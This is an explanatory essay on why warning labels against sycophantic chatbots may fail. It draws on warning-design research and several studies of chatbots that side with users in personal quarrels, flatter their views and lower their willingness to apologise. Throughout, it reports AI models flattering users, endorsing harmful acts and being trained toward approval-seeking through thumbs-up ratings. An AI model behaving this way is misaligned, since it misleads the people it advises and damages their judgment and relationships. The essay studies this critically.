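# Why harm warnings fail when an AI system's hazards feel like benefits

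## What a warning must do, and which hazards are hard to warn about

A warning is a message that names a hazard and its consequences so that people will protect themselves. Bleach bottles, cigarette packs, ladders and betting apps all carry them, and since the 1980s researchers in psychology and ergonomics have studied why some warnings change behavior and others do not. Much of that research concerns products that can burn, poison or crush people. A chatbot that flatters its users and takes their side, by contrast, is pleasant to talk to, and any harm it does to their judgment or relationships causes no pain at the time. This behavior is usually called sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or side with the user even when the facts do not warrant it. Legislators have begun to consider warning labels against it, especially to protect minors (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues,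 2026, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*).

Suppose Dana promises to mind her sister's children on the morning of her sister's job interview, but wakes up exhausted and cancels by text. Her sister rings and shouts at her. That evening, Dana tells a chatbot what happened. It replies warmly that anyone in her state would have needed the rest, that she was right to protect it, and that the shouting was out of line. Throughout the conversation, a banner above the chat states that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The wording comes from a label that Ibrahim and colleagues tested on people discussing their own real quarrels.

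### The steps between a banner and a phone call

The banner can help Dana only if several steps succeed in order. Michael Wogalter, a psychologist at North Carolina State University, and his colleagues described these steps in the communication-human information processing model, or C-HIP. *Preface to the Special Issue* (Mayhorn and Wogalter, 2010) sets out a later version. A source sends a message through some channel to a receiver. The receiver's attention must switch to the message and stay on it. The receiver must then understand and remember it, believe it, and feel motivated enough to act. A failure at any step can end the process. The surroundings (bad lighting, other text on the label, other people in the room) and the receiver's own traits matter throughout. C-HIP has no separate stage for the sense that a warning applies to oneself, which falls somewhere between belief and motivation.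 It deserves its own stage here because that is where the warning to Dana could so plausibly fail.

Dana very likely notices the banner on the first evening. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) reviews the experiments on what catches the eye and lists large bold print, strong contrast, colour, borders and pictorial symbols. Warnings also work best close to the hazard in space and time. When experimenters put one on a file cabinet that people had to handle, 98% of them noticed it. A banner fixed above the chat is close in both respects. But the more often people meet a warning, the less likely they are to notice it again, and by her fortieth conversation Dana hardly notices the banner. Changing the text from time to time helps somewhat. When Wogalter and Brelsford rotated the warnings on alcohol labels, people learned more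 about the hazards than they did from a single fixed label.

Dana may notice the banner without reading it. She is thinking about her sister and watching the reply appear line by line below it, and text that is always there is unlikely to draw her attention from either.

If Dana does read the warning, she also has to understand it. Wogalter and colleagues divide an effective warning into four parts: a signal word such as DANGER or CAUTION, the hazard, the consequences of ignoring it, and a directive on how to avoid it. They want the consequences to be explicit, as in "Severe lung injury can result" rather than "You could be injured". Dana's banner states the hazard and little else. A longer version in the same experiment added a consequence, harm to people's social relationships and well-being. Neither version had a directive, and it is not obvious what the equivalent of "wear gloves" would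 be. Dana can understand every word and still not know what to do differently with the paragraph in front of her.

Whether people believe a warning depends partly on who is behind it and partly on what they already think of the product. Kim, Wogalter and Taylor (2011), in *Safety Beliefs about Consumer Products*, asked 129 people in North Carolina to rate their agreement with a series of statements from 0 to 8. "Most products that I buy are safe" averaged 5.57, while the statement that they read the labels and warnings on nearly every purchase averaged 3.81. Earlier studies cited in the paper suggest the two are linked, because people who think a product is safe or familiar may never look for a warning. So the stages do not run strictly one way, since an opinion that belongs to a late stage can determine whether the next warning gets past the first. Dana's opinion of the chatbot is based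 on months of decent recipes and tidied-up emails.

Even if Dana believes the banner, she may agree that chatbots flatter people and still think the chatbot is right about tonight's quarrel. Psychologists call this the third-person effect, in which people accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest it as one possible reason why sycophancy labels achieve so little. The word "may" makes it easy for Dana to treat this reply as an exception, because the same banner appears above every reply, good or bad, and doesn't help her tell which kind she has received. Warnings that single out the reader seem to do better. In one experiment that Wogalter and colleagues cite, adding the participant's name raised compliance.

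Hazards are also harder to warn about when avoiding them takes more effort or discomfort. A person using bleach can put on gloves, while a person who has been given a flattering account of a quarrel has to re-examine their own conduct and perhaps make an awkward call to someone who is still angry.

### What counts as failure

Because there are so many steps, "the warning worked" can mean very different things. Perception outcomes are changes in how people rate the product, for instance how far they trust it or how objective they think it is. Influence outcomes are changes in how far the product moves people's judgments, intentions or behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues measured both kinds. For perception they asked about trust, objectivity, the quality of the replies and how understood people felt. For influence they asked whether people thought they had been in the right, and whether they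 thought they should apologise, make things better or change something about themselves. (They also asked how likely people were to use the system again, and grouped the answers with perception, though the question sits awkwardly between the two.)

Dana could finish the conversation rating the chatbot as less objective but remain just as sure that she did nothing wrong. The banner would then have changed her perception of the chatbot but not its influence on her. Or she might feel less sure and decide to apologise but never ring, in which case her judgment and intention would have shifted but not her behaviour. Behaviour is the part of influence her sister would care about, but it is also the hardest part for researchers to measure, and the questions about apologising record an intention at best.

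Most trials report their results as a standardised effect, written *d* (or *g*, a close variant with a correction for small samples):

$$d = \frac{\text{mean with the warning} - \text{mean without it}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. On a seven-point scale where answers have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a *d* of 0.2 is a shift of 0.3 points.

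Warnings on sugary drinks can look powerful or useless depending on which outcome researchers measure. Grummon and Hall (2020), in *Sugary drink warnings*, pooled 23 experiments with 16,241 people. The warnings increased negative emotions (*d* = 0.69) and made people think about health effects (0.65). They had a much smaller effect on the belief that the drinks lead to disease (0.15). They reduced choices of sugary drinks in hypothetical shopping tasks by 0.32 and real purchases or consumption by 0.17, but had no detectable effect on how much people liked the drinks.

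The gap between imaginary and real purchases fits a wider pattern. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, describe a meta-analysis of 47 experiments that had succeeded in changing people's intentions. The average effect was 0.66 on intentions and 0.36 on behaviour. In both comparisons, the effect on real behaviour was a little over half the effect on imaginary purchases or intentions, which is a useful rough guide for interpreting trials that measure only intentions.

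Changing people's beliefs about a risk is not always enough to change their behaviour, and it appears not always to be necessary either. *Effectiveness of vaping prevention campaign messages on cognitive and behaviorally proximal outcomes* describes an experiment by Kalaji and colleagues on e-cigarette warnings, with 1,016 American participants aged 18 to 25. A warning written for that age group raised beliefs about the risks but did not change willingness to vape. *Understanding Why Pictorial Cigarette Pack Warnings Increase Quit Attempts* (Brewer, Parada and colleagues, 2019) reports on a trial that put either text or pictorial warnings on the packs of 2,149 smokers for four weeks. The pictorial warnings led to more attempts to quit. Yet pictures of this kind seem to have no effect on smokers' beliefs about risk, according to UNC Gillings School of Global Public Health's *Pictures on cigarette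 warning labels can help smokers kick the habit*, which distinguishes those considered beliefs from the immediate unpleasant reaction to the picture.

How well a warning works also depends on what people have to do in response. *The effectiveness of warning labels for consumers* (2017), a meta-analysis of 243 effects from 66 articles, separates labels meant to make people use less of something from labels meant to make them use it safely. It reports effects as correlations (*r*), where .10 is small, .30 medium and .50 large.

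| Outcome | "Use less" labels | "Use safely" labels |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | .32 | .35 |
| Comprehension | .37 | .29 |
| Recall | .31 | .32 |
| Judgment | .22 | .21 |
| Behaviour | .18 | .39 |

The two columns are similar until the last row. The figures are averages over many studies, so they do not follow one group of readers from stage to stage, but the difference in behaviour makes sense. Gloves let a person keep using the bleach, whereas drinking less means giving up something enjoyable. Dana's banner fits neither column well. Nobody is telling her to give up the chatbot, so it is nominally a "use safely" label, but using the chatbot safely means doubting the answer that made her feel better.

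Researchers who choose among this many outcomes after seeing the data can nearly always find one that favours their view. In the meta-analysis *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings*, pictures beat text on 12 of 17 outcomes, so a sceptic could cite the other five. Researchers can guard against this by preregistering, which means publishing their hypotheses, measures and analysis plan before they collect the data. Ibrahim and colleagues did this and also set in advance the smallest effect they would count as meaningful, a *d* of 0.15.

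### Comfort and flattery

A warning about sycophancy has to distinguish it from emotional validation, which closely resembles it and is often good for people. Emotional validation means responding in a way that makes a person feel understood and accepted. A friend who listens well does this, and a chatbot can do it without flattery.

In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) call a reply sycophantic only if it meets three conditions: the user has expressed or implied a belief, a preference or a view of themselves; the reply moves towards it; and the move compromises honesty or independent judgment, for example by omitting a caveat or leaving a premise unexamined. Warmth or agreement alone is not enough. A reply can be sycophantic without containing a factual error, which matters for Dana because her quarrel has no answer that can be checked. Ibrahim and colleagues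 instructed the chatbot in their experiment to treat every user's actions as reasonable and justified. A chatbot with that instruction would have sided with Dana whatever she had done, so its agreement is not evidence that she was right, even if she was.

The rule is easiest to apply at the extremes. A man whose mother died last week writes that he cannot face the office, that he will resign tomorrow, and that this is surely right. Telling him that his exhaustion makes sense, and that grief can make ordinary work feel pointless, is validation. It would be sycophantic to tell him that he should resign and will never regret it, because that endorses a large decision without considering his savings, his options or the state he is in. If the reply only comforts him and doesn't mention the resignation, he may well take the silence for approval, and Li and colleagues do allow that an omission can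 be sycophantic. Whether this one is depends on how firmly he seems to have decided and on what the next message contains.

Dana has no written guidelines for judging such cases, and she has a stake in the verdict. Even people with guidelines disagree. When three annotators applied the rule to 48 examples, their agreement on the final verdict was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is roughly the lowest value from which researchers usually draw even tentative conclusions.

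### Three properties that make a hazard hard to warn about

A better banner would solve some of Dana's difficulties. Others come from the hazard itself, and three of its properties seem to cause much of the trouble.

One feature that makes a hazard hard to warn about is low imaginability, meaning that people cannot easily picture how the harm would happen to them. Wogalter and colleagues note that pictorial symbols work best for simple, concrete ideas and less well for abstract ones. A designer can draw a hand under a drip of acid, but it is hard to see what they would draw for "your view of your sister has become less fair". Readers have the same difficulty when they try to imagine that harm.

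Hazards are also hard to warn about when they are pleasant, meaning that people enjoy them or feel good about them. People tend to judge risk and benefit by how good or bad a thing feels, a habit psychologists call the affect heuristic, so things they like seem safe. Conner and Norman compared how pleasant people found an activity with how harmful or healthy they judged it to be. With both in the same analysis, pleasantness predicted changes in behaviour (a partial correlation of .13), but the judgment of harm, which most warnings address, did not reliably do so (.05). These are only correlations, and the sugary drink experiments suggest that warnings about pleasant hazards can still work, since people bought less of a drink that they apparently liked as much as before.

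The third is slowness. Slow harm builds up over many exposures, and no single event reveals it. In the studies that Wogalter and colleagues review, people who are more familiar with a product generally notice its warnings less, think it less dangerous and comply less. People who had been injured by a product, or knew someone who had, reported more intention to take care. When harm is slow, people become familiar with the product long before they are injured.

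Five hazards sort roughly as follows.

| Hazard | Can people picture the harm? | Does it feel good? | How fast is the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach | Easily: a burn, a splash in the eye | No | Seconds to minutes |
| Cigarettes | Yes, more so where packs show it | Yes, to most smokers | Decades |
| Sunbathing | Sunburn yes, skin cancer less so | Yes | Hours for a burn, decades for cancer |
| Betting | A lost stake yes, a slide into debt less so | Usually | Minutes for a loss, months or years for debt |
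| A flattering chatbot | Hardly | Yes | A judgment can tilt in one conversation, unfelt; strain and dependence build up |

Individual entries in the table are debatable. Some of the heaviest gamblers are miserable when they bet, and smokers often say they wish they had never started. Cigarettes are still the most instructive example. They are pleasant to use and kill slowly, but the damage they do, such as a diseased lung, can be photographed. Pictures on the pack led to more attempts to quit, so a warning can still help when a hazard is both pleasant and slow.

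The properties can occur separately. Carbon monoxide is invisible and hard to imagine as a threat, but nobody enjoys it and it can kill within hours. Diving off a pier is enjoyable, but its danger is immediate and easy to picture. Quarry dust ruins lungs slowly, and nobody enjoys breathing it. A flattering chatbot combines all three properties, so the failure of a warning label on one cannot by itself show which property caused the failure. Hazards with only one or two of the properties can help identify the cause, and the later sections on imaginability, pleasure and slowness use them to test each property in turn.

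## How validating AI harms users who rate it highly

The argument against Dana's chatbot is that it harms her somewhat by taking her side, and that she likes it too much to notice. Researchers have tested both claims. They find fairly consistently that people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to one that challenges them. The evidence of harm is less settled, because the size and even the direction of the effect depend on what the researchers compared the chatbot with and what they asked people to decide.

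### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, gave 11,587 prompts to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others and counted how often the replies explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. The models did so 49% more often than humans, a headline figure that is easy to misread because it can suggest a smaller gap than the one found on general requests for advice. On those requests, humans affirmed the user 39% of the time, and The Decoder puts the models 38 to 55 percentage points higher. The average model therefore affirmed the user in nearly nine replies out of ten, more than twice the human rate.

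The 49% average also includes posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, according to Stanford University (2026). The researchers used 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero by design. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes one poster who had left rubbish in a park that had no bins. A third set of prompts described harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

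Rates in ordinary use can be much lower. Anthropic sampled conversations with its Claude models from March and April 2026 and picked out those in which people asked for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (quoted in Willison, 2026). These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues, because Anthropic's classifier flagged failures to push back or speak frankly, while Cheng and colleagues deliberately chose many cases in which the user was in the wrong. Anthropic halved the rate in relationship guidance between two versions of its Opus model.

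In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models, including the leading ones of September 2026. Every model, on average, raised more points for the user's leaning than against it, and this slant has not changed significantly since 2024.

### What agreement does to a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues tested how validation affects people in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes in which Reddit users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had not. They then read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a chatbot that the researchers had set up to either endorse or disapprove of their actions.

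After the live chat, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. The imagined disputes produced larger shifts, of 1.5 to 2 points on being right and 1 to 1.5 on making amends. Participants also wrote a letter to the other person, which was the closest measure of actual behaviour. In it, 75% of those who had received the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the sycophantic one.

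Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. In one experiment, an AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told half the participants that a person had written theirs. Participants who were told the reply came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much. In another experiment, the researchers varied the tone, and a warm, chatty reply affected people's judgments no more than a flat, mechanical one with the same verdict. That fits the distinction between comfort and flattery, because people were responding to the verdict rather than the warmth.

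The comparison in these experiments is weak. They compared a flattering chatbot with one that told people they were wrong, and no group went without a conversation. The difference between the two groups therefore cannot show whether flattery made people surer of themselves or criticism made them less sure. Cheng and colleagues did look at neutral replies, but found that people often took them for approval. The researchers also steered participants towards ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*), and judgments about these are easier to shift than judgments about a divorce.

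A later result suggests that the criticism caused much of the effect. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in conflict scenarios, with 1,099 participants. (Lujain Ibrahim also led the trial of the label in Dana's banner, but this is a separate project.) After one conversation, people who had talked to the sycophantic version did not blame the other person more than those who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Both findings can be true, because people can feel more in the right without blaming someone else more. Still, this null result is evidence against expecting one flattering chat to turn Dana against her sister.

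Research on politics has found a similar pattern. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on four political topics with 3,285 people. Sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable chatbots did the opposite. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models, not told to flatter or argue, had no effect on attitudes in these experiments.

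Rathje and colleagues also found that one-sided facts drove the shift in attitudes, while validation drove the enjoyment. If that holds generally, what Dana likes about her chatbot is separable from what misleads her, and she can't tell from her enjoyment how slanted its facts are.

The sycophantic chatbots in those experiments also raised people's opinion of their own intelligence and empathy relative to the average person. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for the same effect over three weeks of use and did not find it (*d* = 0.06).

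### Three weeks of feeling understood

Critics of companion chatbots worry most that people will gradually come to prefer the chatbot to their friends, a harm that a single conversation can't show. Ibrahim and colleagues examined this in five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. In the table, "esteem support" means validation and recognition of a person's strengths.

| Study | People | What they did | Main result |
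|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | Rated the support they would want with a personal problem, from someone close or from an AI | Wanted more emotional (*d* = 0.77) and esteem support (0.64) from people; no difference for information |
| 2 | 391 | Discussed a problem with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot | Sycophantic version gave more emotional (0.54) and esteem support (0.73), but no more information |
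| 3 | 592 | Did the same, then predicted a talk with a friend, relative or partner | Expected more effort to feel understood (0.18); felt they had already talked enough (0.26) |
| 4 | 1,364 | Had 12 conversations over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or had none | Smaller preference for close people over the chatbot as advisers (0.19); less satisfaction with social contact (0.20) |
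| 5 | 500 | Tried all three chatbots without labels and picked one | 54.6% picked the sycophantic one |

Together, the first two studies show that people say they want comfort from those close to them and information from a machine, but a sycophantic machine gives them comfort. The third study suggests that this comfort has a downside. After a chatbot has understood everything at once, explaining the same problem to a friend seems like work.

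The "over time" in the paper's full title applies to only some of these findings. The researchers measured expected effort after a single conversation. After weeks of use, satisfaction with real social contact averaged 5.51 out of 7 among users of the sycophantic chatbot and 5.70 among users of the neutral one. The researchers had preregistered this measure as exploratory. Users of the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with other people as before, and their mood was no better or worse than that of the other chatbot users.

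Users' standard of comparison seems to have changed. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by people than by the chatbot, by 0.56 points. For users of the sycophantic chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. This kind of analysis can't prove which change came first, but the explanation fits Dana's sister, who has done nothing differently and now compares badly with a chatbot that never gets tired of Dana.

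One person would barely notice a difference of a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale. It could matter if it kept growing, or across hundreds of millions of users, but three weeks is too short to tell whether it grows. The researchers also chose topics in which the user was doing something possibly unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, because agreement is most likely to do harm there.

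### What a high rating measures

People in these experiments mostly preferred the agreeable chatbot, but that doesn't mean they want as much flattery as possible. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used different instructions to create four versions of one model: an "objective" version told to put accuracy first while staying respectful, a mildly sycophantic version, a strongly sycophantic version, and a baseline with no special instructions. They first tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. Then 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions.

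| Version | Correct under pressure |
|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

The objective version was by far the most reliable but received the worst ratings. On a five-point scale, people gave it 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version, and they were also less satisfied with it. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the baseline, however. Conlon and Schwardmann found something similar with decisions about money, where users rated an extra-sycophantic chatbot as very slightly less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. People seem to rate a chatbot lower when it contradicts them, but not much higher when it is more agreeable than usual.

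Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval on different tasks, so they did not show anyone choosing a wrong answer over a right one. Their instructions also changed warmth along with agreement, and the objective version may just have been bad at disagreeing nicely. The sycophantic versions were less reliable, but this did users no detectable harm. People changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, and in a second experiment, where 198 people revised emails with a chatbot's feedback, the final drafts were equally good. The objective version left people less confident after 13.9% of discussions, compared with 3.6% for the baseline, which might have lowered its ratings.

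Companies that train their models on such ratings can make the models more flattering. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. A BBC headline that Cheng and colleagues cite called the update "dangerously" sycophantic. By OpenAI's account, it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down to the training signal, and users who tried the update before its full release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable numbers. Even without that update, many users grew attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, they protested, and the company soon brought the old model back for paying customers.

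Ratings from real conversations show when users' approval fades. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports an automated analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The analysis looked for conversations that risked "disempowerment", meaning that they could lead users to form distorted beliefs, make value judgments that were not really theirs, or act in ways they would not otherwise endorse. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations carried a severe risk, but the rate was considerably higher when people discussed relationships or lifestyle.

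Users gave conversations with moderate or severe risk more thumbs-up than average, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows how users develop emotional dependency on Claude*. But according to the summary *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, they tended to rate exchanges poorly when they appeared to have acted on what the chatbot told them. The analysis had to infer from the text whether anyone had acted, and the ratings come only from people who chose to rate. Still, the reversal makes sense. Dana gives her thumbs-up on the evening of the quarrel, when she has been comforted and nothing has happened yet. To correct it, she would have to return to the same chat after a bad phone call with her sister and see a connection between the chat and the call.

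### Why the slant is hard to see

Dana might not see the connection even then, because the chatbot may not have told her anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats sycophancy as biased sampling. A sycophantic source picks examples that would be typical if the user's theory were true, instead of drawing them from the world as it is, as an honest source would. A user who doesn't know this will mistake those examples for an honest sample.

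Suppose Dana thinks her sister is either generally unfair to her, and was at fault in 80% of their past disagreements, or fair, and was at fault in 20%. Dana starts out 60% sure that her sister is unfair, so the odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Each example of a disagreement where her sister was at fault multiplies those odds by 4 (80 divided by 20), and each example where she wasn't divides them by 4.

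In truth the sister is fair. A candid friend who picked five past disagreements at random would typically come up with one in which the sister was at fault and four in which she wasn't. Dana's odds would fall to about 0.02, and she would be 98% sure that her sister is fair. The chatbot has heard Dana's theory and picks four disagreements with the sister at fault and one without:

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4}\times\frac{4^4}{4}=96$$

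Dana is 99% sure that her sister is unfair, based on odds of 96 to 1. All five disagreements really happened, and Dana weighed each of them correctly. Her one mistake was assuming that the chatbot had drawn them from the whole history.

Batista and Griffiths prove that a group of such users learns nothing on average. If a hundred people shared Dana's starting beliefs, about 60 would tell the chatbot that the sister is unfair and 40 that she is fair. After enough conversation, roughly 60 would be nearly certain that she is unfair and 40 nearly certain that she is fair, so the group's average belief that she is unfair would still be 60%.

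The model also implies a limit on warnings. If Dana knew exactly how the chatbot chose its examples, she would give them no weight and stay at 60%. She would avoid the false certainty, but she would still need the friend to learn that her sister is fair.

In one test of this idea, 557 people saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the hidden rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 becomes more confident without learning anything. After three rounds with an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% of participants had found the rule, and average confidence had risen by 5.4 points out of 100. Among those shown random even numbers instead, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 56.8 points. A chatbot instructed to confirm people's guesses did about as badly as the ordinary one. People have no pride at stake in this puzzle, and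 the ordinary chatbot may only have been continuing a pattern, as language models tend to do, but the result for the user is the same.

People notice sycophancy when it is crude. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT. Users complained about replies that opened with words such as "Beautiful" and "Perfect". Some had given the chatbot business ideas they knew were bad, and it approved them. Others compared its answers with another chatbot's, noticed that it reversed itself when they rephrased a question, or posed as a different person. These users had already become suspicious, so we can't tell from their posts how many users never do. Some forum members wanted the affirmation anyway, particularly those dealing with trauma or isolation.

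Even suspicious users can misremember how an AI behaved. One recalled the April version of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable, which seems inconsistent with OpenAI having withdrawn the flattering update at the end of April.

Most of these checks need a known right answer or a second opinion, and Dana's quarrel has neither unless she thinks to retell it as if she were her sister. Flattery can also be restrained. When a user asked about having deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed, a model replied that the actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. Schneier (2026), in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, quotes that reply and notes that participants found sycophantic and objective answers equally neutral. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable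 ones as highly biased. Appearing objective makes the problem worse, because in one experiment by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic replies had more effect on people who thought the adviser was objective.

### When advice pulled people back

Conlon and Schwardmann tested the fear that sycophantic advice drives people further in the direction they already lean, and on average found the opposite. Each of their roughly 1,500 participants faced ten decisions out of a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger, how to invest some savings, or what tax a household owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either chatted with an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, chatted with an extra-sycophantic one, or went straight to the decision. The measure was the distance between people who had leaned in opposite directions:

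$$\Delta = \text{gap after chatting} - \text{gap without chatting}$$

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people by 0.22 standard deviations (Δ = −0.22), about a fifth of the original gap. It was sycophantic by the researchers' measure, since 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning. But the other 38% evidently did some good, and people became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers who predicted the result, 82% had expected the chatbot to drive people apart.

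With the extra-sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the points supported the user's leaning, and the benefit almost disappeared (−0.03). Even then, people did not end up further apart than those who had not chatted.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and discount it, whereas Batista and Griffiths assume users don't. Consistent with that suggestion, people who used AI at least weekly were pulled back more than occasional users. If Conlon and Schwardmann are right, users already learn from experience some of what a warning is supposed to teach, at least about taxes and savings.

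The 30 tasks differ from Dana's quarrel in ways that probably matter. The chatbot received a full description of each problem, so it could supply a fact or an argument the participant had missed, but it has only Dana's account of the quarrel. None of the tasks asked people to judge something they had already done to someone they cared about. Moral content alone does not seem to explain the difference, because the chatbot pulled people back in the moral tasks too. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may do more damage where people's identity is at stake, and name politics and personal conflict as possible examples.

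Their experiment also had the control group that Cheng and colleagues lacked, and its results weaken the premise that validating AI harms its users. A flattering chatbot leaves people surer that they were right than a critical one does, but this doesn't show that it leaves them worse off than keeping the quarrel to themselves. For most practical decisions, an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot may well be better than no advice. To settle Dana's case, researchers would need to recruit people in the middle of a real quarrel, give half of them an ordinary chatbot and the other half nothing, and count how many in each group called the other person.

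## Harms that people cannot picture

Even if researchers ran that experiment and found that chatbots like Dana's do stop people from making the call, Dana would still struggle to imagine this happening to her. How easily someone can imagine a harm depends on how it comes about as well as on the outcome. Dana can picture bleach splashing into her eye and burning it. She can perhaps also picture two sisters who no longer speak, but not how a few friendly paragraphs from a chatbot would lead to that.

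How easily people can picture a harm is different from how likely, familiar or distant it is. Plane crashes are very rare, but anyone who has seen a disaster film can picture one. Hardly anybody has encountered a shark, but an attack is easy to imagine. Smokers can picture the hospital bed even though lung cancer takes decades to develop. High blood pressure is common, and most families know someone who has it, but few people could describe what it does to an artery.

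### Judging likelihood by what comes to mind

In 1973 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Most people say K is more often the first letter of English words than the third, because words are easier to search for by their first letter, but K is more common as the third. The habit is usually sensible, since common things tend to be easier to recall. It misleads people when something other than frequency, such as news coverage, makes examples easy to recall.

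Memory is less help in judging things that have never happened to us. In 1982, Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge these using the simulation heuristic, in which they imagine how a situation would unfold and judge an outcome by how easily they can imagine it happening. In their best-known example, two men reach the airport half an hour after their flights were due to leave. One learns that his plane left on time, the other that his was delayed and left five minutes ago. Nearly everyone thinks the second man will be more upset, although both missed their flights, because it is easier to imagine him catching his.

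Neither heuristic helps Dana much. If she searches her memory for people whom a chatbot has harmed in this way, she probably finds none. A friend whose chatbot has made him less fair to his wife doesn't know it, so he can't tell her. This matters because when psychologists tested several accounts of how students judge the risks of different causes of death, the cases that students could recall among people they knew predicted their judgments best. Simulation doesn't help much either, because when Dana tries to imagine being talked into a wrong view of her sister, she pictures being right, which is how it would feel.

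Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, reported an experiment with 97 undergraduates before the 1976 US presidential election. Students who imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning became more inclined to expect that candidate to win. The effect can extend to behaviour. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, describe homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television and were later more likely to subscribe to it.

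That chapter reprints a 1985 paper in which Sherman and his colleagues asked what happens when an event is hard to imagine. They told students that a new illness was spreading on campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as low energy, muscle aches and headaches. Others read about an inflamed liver, a malfunctioning nervous system and a vague sense of disorientation. Within each group, some students only read the description, while others also tried to imagine having the illness. Imagining the easy symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch it, but trying to imagine the difficult ones made them think it less likely.

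So people who try to picture a harm and fail may end up feeling safer than if they had never tried. The longer version of Dana's banner mentions harm to "social relationships and well-being", which is about as hard to picture as an inflamed liver. If the banner also told her to imagine that harm, it might reassure her. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from one small experiment about an invented disease that measured only what students thought, not whether they took precautions. There seems to have been no large direct replication.

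A warning can also help readers picture a harm by describing how it comes about. In 1989 Hendrickx, Vlek and Oppewal distinguished frequency information, about how often something goes wrong, from scenario information, about how it could go wrong. They found that both affected people's judgments of risk. In a later experiment on sexually transmitted infections, however, frequencies made participants feel more susceptible to chlamydia, whereas scenarios seemed to do so only for those who were not in a relationship. Neither changed how susceptible participants felt to HIV.

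Facts and imagined consequences may work better together. MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* cites research by Sinclair and colleagues which found that pairing the two improved people's perception of risks during the Covid-19 pandemic. In related work by the same group, imagining a personalised scenario raised the perceived risk of transmission only for older adults. A chatbot warning could include a scenario, but nobody can yet say how often the harm occurs. Researchers can estimate how often a chatbot flatters users, but not how many users in a thousand fall out with a relative because of it.

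### What the pictures on cigarette packs do

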